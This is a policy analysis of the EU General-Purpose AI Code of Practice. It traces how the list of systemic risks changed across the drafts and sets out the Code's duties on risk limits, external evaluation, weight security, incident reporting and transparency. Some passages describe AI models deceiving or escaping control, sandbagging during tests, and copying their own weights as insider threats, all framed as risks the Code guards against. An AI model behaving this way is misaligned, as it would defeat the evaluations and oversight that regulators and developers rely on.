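The Commission that received the Code had different priorities from the one that proposed the AI Act. In 2024, between the European elections and the new Commission taking office, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on how to close Europe's innovation gap with its competitors. The new Commission followed it with a "competitiveness compass" and, in April 2025, an action plan to make Europe a leading AI continent, partly by cutting red tape. It also abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for consumers to claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

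According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the Code faced a problem because the chairs were turning general duties into detailed ones while the Commission was promising to simplify its rules. Detail can make rules somewhat simpler to follow, because a company may find ten clear steps easier than one vague duty. But lobbyists can also cite the number of steps as a burden. Google argued in its paper to the German finance ministry that the draft contradicted the Commission's own goal of simplification.

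When the final text appeared, Virkkunen recommended it to companies in terms that matched the Commission's new agenda, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The newspaper Dawn reported that EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had watered the Code down. The Commission's influence on the late shortening cannot be separated from other causes, because the chairs had promised a clearer text and both companies and campaigners had complained about its length.

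The agenda had a more definite effect on the law itself. In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the Act's deadlines but said the date for implementing the Code was open to discussion, and suggested the end of the year. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. In March 2026, as the governments worked on their joint position in the Council, Agence Europe reported in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* that they wanted a fixed timetable and clearly defined powers for the AI Office. Under the law they agreed with Parliament that summer, they nevertheless lost the Board's joint say over whether any later code is adequate.

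## Which dangers developers must assess

The lawmakers' letter of March 2025 was about the Code's list of dangers that providers of models with systemic risk have to look for. The Act left that list to the Code, and the chairs changed it in every version. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation stayed mandatory throughout. Most of the argument was about discrimination, which started out mandatory and ended up optional.

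Every signatory must treat a mandatory risk as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model. It must analyse the risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and hold the model back if the risk exceeds that level. With an optional risk, the signatory first decides whether the risk is systemic for its model, and these duties apply only if it decides that it is.

### The list in four versions

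| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattack | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
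| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Mandatory, within loss of human oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Major accidents | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Harm to democratic processes, beyond manipulation | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
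| Harm to the environment | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Non-human welfare | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic, and said signatories "may" identify others. They had not yet settled how to choose the risks on the list, and asked readers how to decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated abuse images.

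The criteria came five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some repeated the Act's definition, starting with whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned the harm itself, including whether it could spread quickly or be impossible to undo. Three more were practical, covering whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether developers can assess it in the model itself, and whether existing work shows how to assess at least part of it.

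The chairs also put the optional risks in a separate list in that draft. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split between mandatory and optional risks to this draft, but the first draft already had a looser version of it. The new list was also ambiguous, because signatories would "commit" to considering the optional risks under one heading, while the chairs only invited them to under another.

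The table does not show some changes to the mandatory risks. Manipulation at first covered large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation" of knowledge. In the final text it means the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers. Assessing false content in general is now optional, including most of the inaccurate news that Reporters Without Borders had worried about.

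The first draft listed automated AI research as a danger in its own right, because models doing this research could greatly speed up development, with unpredictable results. The final text instead requires signatories to consider models that create or improve other models as one way humans might lose control. Signatories don't have to treat faster progress as a danger by itself.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

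The second draft has the most detailed entry on discrimination. It covers "large-scale, illegal discrimination" that results from a model's own tendencies. The chairs gave the examples of organisations using a model widely in high-stakes automated decisions, and of developers building many products on one model and passing its bias on to all of them. The chairs excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse, so the category would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to reject women.

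Suppose hundreds of recruitment tools run on one model, and the model rates CVs lower when they mention a women's sports team. Under this draft, the developer would have had to test for such bias and define an unacceptable level of it, even if every company using the model had its own legal duties.

Google and Microsoft then asked member states, in identical words, to support making assessment of the risk optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had coordinated, though both may instead have copied a text from a trade association.

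In the *Third Draft*, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", as the companies had asked. The appendix listed it as a "risk to non-discrimination" alongside risks to privacy and freedom of expression. A signatory would have to assess this risk only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and the signatory could reasonably foresee that its model posed it. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 pointed out that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

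In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. Those laws included the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The chairs of the safety chapter seem to have believed in this link to the most advanced capabilities. When the Code came out in July, they published a statement calling it the "core component" of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The bargaining over the text was finished by then, so they had less reason to say this if they didn't believe it.

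But the same consideration was first on the chairs' list of criteria in December, and they had included discrimination anyway. By March they were applying it more strictly, and the companies' lobbying is one possible reason. The evidence doesn't show whether the companies persuaded the chairs, pressured them, or asked for a change the chairs were already about to make.

### The final method, step by step

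Signatories now follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

1. The signatory starts with four "specified" risks, which it must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
2. It compiles a list of other risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. The list has to draw on five broad types, namely risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chairs name about 20 examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, concentration of power and abuse images.
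3. It also looks for evidence in research, records of past incidents and near misses, and what it knows about similar models. It must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel.
4. It analyses the nature of each risk on that list. Three characteristics are "essential" and repeat the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the EU market, and spread along the value chain. Six more "contribute", among them whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or its reach.
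5. It considers where each risk might come from. The possible sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how people can get access to it.
6. It decides which risks are systemic, adds them to the four, and writes scenarios of how each might come about.

In the recruitment case, the developer has to consider discrimination at step 2, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it "will" draw upon. It can no longer skip the subject by saying that it foresaw nothing. At step 4, the impact and spread are easy to show, since hundreds of tools share the model, but specificity is much harder because weaker models are biased too. A developer that stops there can leave discrimination off its list of systemic risks. It could also find, in step 5, that the chairs named "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, which suggests that discrimination can qualify.

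The final Code still treats the four specified systemic risks differently from others, contrary to what Torchio and Goodgeri write. For each specified risk, the signatory must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, while for any other systemic risk it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. Torchio and Goodgeri also want the Commission to add discrimination to the specified risks at the next review, which would require signatories to define capability levels for it too.

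They are right that the optional half of the procedure could still matter. The final text is the first version to name public mental health. Some people have developed delusions or harmed themselves after conversations with chatbots that flatter their users, and providers must now at least consider whether their models pose a systemic risk of this kind.

It is unclear how hard providers will look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document from a non-profit that tests advanced AI, uses those four as its main categories and adds a step for finding others. A company that copied this structure would comply with the Code, but would probably spend most of its effort on the four specified risks.

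### The dispute over fundamental rights

The critics make their fullest case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT wrote it a week after the third draft came out, when the optional list was weaker than it is now, but its main arguments are also relevant to the final text.

Its best argument concerns the other laws the chairs relied on. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems rather than models, and mainly to high-risk systems. A general chatbot that gives worse career advice to people who write in a minority dialect might not be covered. Recruitment tools count as high-risk, but their makers have to address only the risks they can reduce through design or technical information, and they usually can't retrain someone else's model. Under the third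 draft, they would not have been entitled to see what the model's developer had done to detect bias.

The remaining laws have similar gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers" and has no duties specific to fundamental rights. Data protection law applies, but regulators were still working out how it applies to models. CDT says little about ordinary discrimination law, which lets a rejected applicant sue the employer. But the applicant would first have to find out about the bias, and a ruling against one employer would leave the model unchanged.

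In late March, 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and Article 19, made a joint appeal to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They were also responding to the chairs' hope of making compliance easy by building on companies' existing safety frameworks. They wrote that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code modelled on them would have the same gaps.

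The letter also cites the international report on AI safety that Bengio chaired, which treats biased outputs, privacy violations and abuse images as established harms of general-purpose AI. Bengio was now chairing one of the groups that had made assessing those harms optional. The two positions don't really contradict each other, though they look awkward together, because the report surveys harms of every kind and the Act's definition covers only some of them.

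Companies often complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. On discrimination, this complaint depends on the narrow reading, in which a systemic risk must come from what the most advanced models can do. Under that reading, bias in ordinary models is a matter for other laws.

Others defend a short list on practical grounds, whatever the definition means. A company can write a test for whether a model helps someone find software vulnerabilities, but not for something as broad as "risks to society as a whole". *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) lists concrete risks to test for among the Code's advantages over earlier voluntary frameworks. A company that has too many risks to assess may also assess all of them badly.

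This is a reasonable argument for keeping the list short, but not for leaving out discrimination. Researchers have measured bias in language models for years, and the civil society letter cites a working taxonomy of hazards published by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. The chairs themselves included discrimination in December, when testability was one of their criteria. In March they dropped the practical criteria, explaining that these might change or depend on the company.

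WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, complained in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the final text put private-sector interests before civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

### Which reading the definition supports

The Act's definition of systemic risk first requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its later references to reach and fundamental rights explain why a risk's impact on the EU market is significant, and don't offer a second way for a risk to qualify. The wording therefore supports the companies and the chairs over Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, which argues that large-scale adoption of a model can be enough.

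CDT relies heavily on Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. A recital can help to interpret a definition but can't override it, and this one presents these harms as risks that international approaches have identified. But the same recital mentions CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The chairs cited it in support of their four specified risks, so they can't easily dismiss it as irrelevant to discrimination.

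The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 51. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, even if its capabilities are not. If only frontier capabilities can create systemic risks, the provider of such a model would have extra duties but possibly no risks to apply them to. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

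Much depends on what "specific" means. If it means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, even manipulation and cyberattacks may not qualify, since weaker models can write scam emails and simple malware. The chairs addressed this by describing these risks in terms of scale and sophistication, such as significantly lowering the barriers for attackers. They could have described discrimination similarly, as the part of the problem that gets worse as models improve.

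There is some evidence that some discrimination risks grow with a model's capabilities. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Such a risk would meet the Code's test for a "contributing" characteristic, which is that the risk increases with capabilities, but not necessarily the test for an "essential" one.

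The definition therefore allows the chairs to require a link to advanced capabilities, but it gives them no good reason to rule out discrimination in advance, as the third draft nearly did. The final text is probably closer to the Act's meaning, because signatories must consider discrimination and then apply the Act's conditions. In doubtful cases, the Code refers signatories back to the Act's definition and the AI Office's guidance, so the meaning of "specific" is still open.

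### Why loss of control stayed

Loss of control was on the mandatory list in every draft. The chairs renamed it "loss of human oversight" in the second draft, then changed it back after participants said the original name was clearer. They also expanded the entry from one line about powerful autonomous models to a description of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, for reasons that include deception, self-replication and the pursuit of power.

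Loss of control is probably the hardest of the four risks to test, and the chairs could point to less actual harm from it than from discrimination. It easily meets the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, because a weak model cannot resist its operators. That requirement favours dangers that have hardly occurred yet over those that ordinary models already cause, which the chairs evidently accepted. They also wrote the precautionary principle into the chapter, asking signatories to take account of where research is heading when they identify risks.

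This fits the chairs' backgrounds, since several had worked on these dangers, but it is weak evidence of how well they stood up to industry. Companies lobbied against including discrimination and complained about manipulation, but they don't seem to have asked the chairs to drop loss of control. Manipulation is a better test of the chairs' independence, because they kept it on the mandatory list even though companies had argued that it depends on the product built around a model. Critics of the discrimination rule had used much the same argument.

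## What developers must do about those dangers

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments for dealing with the dangers on a signatory's list. Signatories test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is too high, they hold the model back, add safeguards, and assess it again. They also report to the AI Office, keep watching the model after release, and put specific people in charge.

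The chairs' outline of these duties dates from the European Commission's first draft in November 2024, which had 16 measures for providers of models with systemic risk, from a written safety framework to public transparency. Later versions changed how strict each duty was and how much outsiders could check.

### From 16 commitments to ten

The second draft had 19 commitments for these providers, the third had 16, and the final chapter has ten. Of the 16 commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nine stayed separate and two merged into one. Four became measures or part of an appendix under other commitments, and signatories still have to follow them. The remaining one, protection for whistleblowers, is no longer a duty.

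| Third draft, March 2025 | Place in the final chapter | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Commitment 1 | Kept |
| 2. Assessment along the model's whole life | Measure 1.2 | Merged |
| 3. Identifying risks | Commitment 2 | Kept, with a fuller procedure |
| 4. Analysing risks | Commitment 3 | Kept |
| 5. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Commitment 4 | Kept, in firmer words |
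| 6. Safety mitigations | Commitment 5 | Kept |
| 7. Security mitigations | Commitment 6 | Kept, without a named standard |
| 8. Model Reports | Commitment 7 | Kept |
| 9. Adequacy assessments | Measure 1.3 | Merged into a yearly review |
| 10. Allocating responsibility | Commitment 8 | Kept |
| 11. Independent external assessors | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 | Merged, narrower in scope |
| 12. Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 | Kept |
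| 13. No retaliation against whistleblowers | An example under Measure 8.3 | Dropped as a duty |
| 14. Notifications | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Merged |
| 15. Documentation | Commitment 10 | Merged with 16 |
| 16. Public transparency | Commitment 10 | Merged with 15, new exemptions |

The performance indicators, which the chairs had already removed in March, are a clearer loss. In the second draft, for example, they had proposed that 80% of the tests a company used for its highest level of risk should be state of the art, and that outside researchers should get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Without such targets, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough and whether it gave researchers access soon enough.

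### The written framework

Some leading developers already had a document much like the Safety and Security Framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the European Commission's final text, a signatory's framework has to cover:

- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it would need as risks grow;
- when it expects its models to become more dangerous;
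- the points during development at which it will run extra tests;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to release a model.

A company can truthfully answer the last point by writing that outsiders have no say. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model is in the systemic-risk category, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

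The forecasting requirements became less demanding during drafting. The second draft would have required companies to estimate when they would reach every level of risk they had not yet reached, and to describe the milestones, such as changes in test scores, that they expected to see first. The final text drops the milestones and requires companies to estimate only when they will exceed the highest level that any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability, and may rely on forecasts they made with other developers. A regulator will still see the companies' own predictions of when their models will become more dangerous, with the assumptions behind them.

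A company has to reassess its framework every 12 months, compared with every six in the second draft. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident. The review covers whether the framework suits the company's models and whether the company has followed it. The company has to record any lapses and the reasons for them. The four-week deadline for adequacy assessments, which industry had disliked, now applies to completing the framework itself.

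### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Like the Act, the final chapter sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Each signatory chooses its own limit, normally by defining "tiers" for each danger based on what a model can do.

Suppose a developer defines three tiers of cyberattack capability. At the lowest tier, a model helps beginners use known hacking tools. At the middle tier, it finds and exploits new flaws in ordinary software. At the highest, it breaks into well-defended networks without human help. The developer must be able to measure which tier a model has reached, and must describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so that the developer has already thought about the next step up.

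If tests then put a new model in the middle tier, the developer must determine whether its safeguards, such as filters that block requests for attack code, reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It must leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed some of its abilities, and users may find ways around the filters. If the risk is still too high, the developer can't release the model, continue developing it, or use it internally until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to restrict access to it or withdraw it.

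The wording of this rule became firmer. In the third draft's commitment, companies promised only to use the comparison between risks and limits "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed, with details left to the draft's measures. Under the final text, they "will only proceed" if they have found the risks acceptable.

Companies' risk limits are harder to compare under the final Code than they would have been under the second draft. In that draft, the chairs wanted companies to define their risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final text has neither provision, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

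A signatory may update its framework whenever it considers this appropriate. It must justify its limits, record how and why it changed them, and show the AI Office the updated framework within five business days, so there would be a written record if it raised a limit the month before a model crossed it. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies will choose their own limits, but overstates the protection by arguing that they can't loosen them just before a release because they have to define them in advance.

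#### The quality of the tests

A company could also appear to stay below its limits by testing badly. Signatories therefore have to try to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools and more computing time or by training it further on the task. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse when it detects a test.

For the most severe risks, the second draft measured this effort against a company's leading research projects. The final text measures it against the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so a company worried about criminal hackers has to get as much out of the model as those hackers could. This standard is easier to defend because it ties the effort to the danger, but the company has to estimate how skilled the hackers are.

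The qualifications for evaluators that companies had disliked, such as a PhD, are now only "indicative", and three years of relevant work is enough.

### External evaluation

The chairs had to decide whether companies could do all this testing themselves. The first draft had a measure on independent expert assessment. According to the notes in the second draft, some participants found it too weak, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. All of them wanted to know who would count as a qualified assessor.

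#### The drafts

The second draft required a company to use outside assessors for a risk if it couldn't show that its model posed no more of that risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company could count two models as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks, and it could ask the AI Office when in doubt.

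The chairs made several concessions to companies that feared delay or interference. Companies could disagree with their assessors if they explained why in their report. Companies that searched in good faith for an assessor and found nobody suitable could rely on their own tests. Assessors did not have to be based in the EU, and the chairs wanted the EU to be able to recognise tests by government bodies elsewhere.

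The third draft made outside assessment the default, requiring companies to obtain it before every release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that had taken part in the drafting, thought the chairs had considerably diluted the Code's safeguards since the first draft. But it welcomed the new rule on outside assessment because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

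The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) reported that some industry groups were still calling the external assessments "burdensome". Under the second draft, either added risk or a lack of expertise was enough to call for outside assessors. Companies wanted the Code to require both conditions, and even then only to encourage outside assessment.

#### The final rule

The chairs refused. A signatory's own expertise no longer makes any difference, so a company with the best safety researchers in the world still needs outsiders. For each systemic risk, it works through these steps:

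1. It checks whether its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with regard to that risk. If so, it needs no external evaluation of it.
2. Otherwise it looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
3. It chooses evaluators with expertise in the danger, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must not depend on the company financially or in any other way, and must agree to keep commercial secrets.
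4. It gives them enough time, information and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the chairs consider at least 20 business days appropriate for the testing.
5. It includes any available reports from them in what it sends the AI Office, and explains why it chose them.
6. If it can't find anyone suitable, it may rely on its own tests, but must count the lack of outside testing as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

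Searching for evaluators for 20 business days and testing for another 20 takes eight weeks. A company can do much of this during model development, but not if it starts the search shortly before launch.

The chairs narrowed the role of outside assessors. The third draft required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations. Outside assessors test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, but the company alone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second draft also expected the AI Office to recognise certain assessors, which would have made the choice of assessor less dependent on the company, but the final text does not include this.

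The company therefore picks its own evaluators and, in many cases, presumably pays them. The definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the company but sets no threshold, so it is unclear what share of its income a small testing firm may earn from one developer.

#### The exemption for safe models

Most disputes about this rule will probably concern the exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer. A company has to compare its new model with a "safe reference model", which must either have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well. The chairs assume this for a company's own models, but to use a competitor's model, the company would need access to the weights and everything else required to assess the risks itself.

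The comparison must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on tests of both general ability and abilities specific to the danger. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

Because of the condition about general ability, a new model that is much better at reasoning but no better at answering questions about viruses would normally still need outside testing for biological weapons. The company may disregard a minor improvement only if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The exemption therefore suits smaller versions of existing models, and new flagship models should rarely qualify.

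The Code's rule on reference models is weakest for older models. Those released before July 2025 can serve as reference models although nobody assessed them under the Code. On publication day, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the market. A later model that did no better than one of these could avoid external evaluation even if nobody had tested either model to the Code's standard, unless the company had reason to believe the older one was unsafe. This matters less with each generation, because new flagship models soon outperform the older ones.

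#### Testing after release

Signatories also have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the exemption applies. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if there is any. Signatories have to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

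Industry had objected to the "non-restrictive" access in the second draft and suggested that companies could rely on ordinary outside research or on bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The final text lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model, but they don't replace access for evaluators.

The chairs also kept a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to sue or cut off researchers who test a model in good faith. Researchers lose this protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. A company can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks). The second draft had proposed a notice period of 60 days.

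In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* assessed eight developers against these rules, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Institute had campaigned for mandatory outside testing, so its use of the rules is not a neutral endorsement, but it shows that campaigners can judge companies by the chapter whether or not they signed it.

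### Protecting the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The chairs' second and third drafts required companies to reach at least the third level, SL3, on a security scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks security by the attackers it can withstand. In the third draft, SL3 meant withstanding well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.

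In the final text, each company defines its own "Security Goal", and RAND's report appears only as an example of relevant guidance. The goal still has to cover insiders and non-state attackers. The chairs define a non-state attack as the work of roughly ten experienced professionals over several months, with up to €1 million, major hacking infrastructure and no existing access to the company. The required protection therefore looks much the same as before, but the company has more choice in how to achieve it. It can replace most of the measures the chairs list, such as encrypting stored weights, with others that achieve the same aim, if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

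Protection against states is weaker. The second draft encouraged companies to work towards RAND's level four if they expected attacks by states, and the third draft mentioned levels four and five as higher goals. The final text requires companies to cover "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model.

The chairs kept the third draft's idea that an AI model can itself be an insider threat. Companies must isolate their models, for example in virtual machines, so that the models can't copy their own weights to another computer. Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering.

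A model is exempt from all these security rules if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Reports to the AI Office

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to write a Model Report justifying the release. The report must include test results, the safeguards and their limitations, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For each relevant test, the signatory must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can check the company's interpretation. The company also has to outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

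Companies do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The second draft required them to send the report by the day of release and encouraged them to send it two weeks earlier. The final text keeps the deadline but drops the encouragement. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risks. The Office may therefore not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the model's release.

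The chairs' first draft required the report to match the documents a company used to make its own decision. Respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff began it. The chairs dropped the requirement in the second draft. The AI Office therefore gets an explanation written for a regulator, which may be tidier than the discussion that led to the decision.

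Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it. They must update it when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip a six-monthly update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or they will release a better one within a month.

### Responsibility inside the company

Signatories have to divide four tasks among their staff and boards. In the Code's model, a board committee oversees the management of systemic risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their own work creates, and another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitors this work. Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board. A company that follows this model as appropriate to its risks is presumed to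 have met the requirement, but it may organise itself differently. Either way, it has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

This differs little from the second draft, in which the chairs suggested a chief risk officer and an audit committee as performance indicators. The idea comes from banks and other companies that have long separated the people who take risks from the people who check them.

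AI developers had only partly adopted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that Anthropic's rules for its more dangerous models provided for audits of its security programme, with results reported to management. It found no published safety framework for three of the developers it compared.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the second draft, the chairs left companies to judge what that meant in each case. The final text sets deadlines that run from the day a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

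| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for five years, up from one year in the second draft.

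The last row of the table could matter to the critics of the Code's list of risks. The second draft told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and its examples left out breaches of fundamental rights. Those breaches now have their own reporting deadline, which applies even to a company that has decided discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model. If a recruitment tool illegally rejected women because of bias in the underlying model, the model's developer would probably have to report it once it found out.

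Companies won their argument about near misses, incidents that almost happened. The final text requires companies to mention them only when they seem connected to an actual incident.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to provide confidential channels for reporting wrongdoing, acknowledge each report within seven days, and protect the person who made it from dismissal, demotion or harassment. The chairs based most of this on an existing EU whistleblower directive. The third draft shortened these rules. Companies would promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell staff every year about any mailbox the AI Office set up for this purpose.

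The final text lists not retaliating as one of seven examples of a healthy "risk culture". A company must promote such a culture but doesn't have to follow any particular example. The directive still applies, and the chairs stated that the Code does not affect it.

The most likely explanation is a weak legal basis. The chairs had derived the duty from Article 87 of the Act, which applies the directive to breaches of the Act, but a code has to spell out Articles 53 and 55. They evidently didn't think existing law was enough. In their July 2025 statement, they called whistleblower protection a legal gap and asked the AI Office to open its own channel, where people could report anonymously and have the same rights as when they report to national authorities.

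### What the public can see

The public lost access to more information than the AI Office did. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks and their Model Reports, or similar documents such as the "model cards" that many already released. They could remove details that would increase the risks if published, or trade secrets whose publication would bring little benefit. Companies had already complained that publishing the reports was too much work and went beyond the Act.

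The third draft limited this to information the public needed "to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had joined three of the working groups, complained that the requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

The final rule keeps that limit. A company has to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The members of Parliament who protested in July about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency were partly right. The exemptions and the reduction to summaries seem to have come late, but the chairs had already made publication conditional in March.

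A company will usually be the first to decide whether publication is necessary. One that prefers secrecy can argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not reduce any risk. Without a published summary, it is harder for researchers and journalists to compare developers or to notice that a company has raised its limits.

### How much of this was new

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how much companies were already doing. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the study on its website the day after the Code came out. Its eight researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each measure under all 16 safety commitments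 in the third draft. The documents were mostly safety frameworks and the reports that companies release with new models. For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

The chairs had therefore not invented most of their rules, which weakens the claim that the Code was unworkable.

But the researchers wrote that the finding was no indication of legal compliance. A passage could be relevant to a measure without meeting it in full, and a company may not do what it has publicly promised. Five companies out of more than a dozen can also be a minority, and the five could differ from one measure to the next, so it's possible that no single company was doing most of what the draft required.

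AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that no company's framework fully covered all four dangers that signatories must assess. Anthropic's omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. CSET cites reviews that found that almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms had reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

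The individual measures were mostly familiar, but having to follow all of them at once, and account for it to a regulator that can issue fines, was a large change for most developers. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks a commitment that the AI Office can check, whereas a company that drops a voluntary policy may face bad publicity.

### Outside verdicts on the chapter

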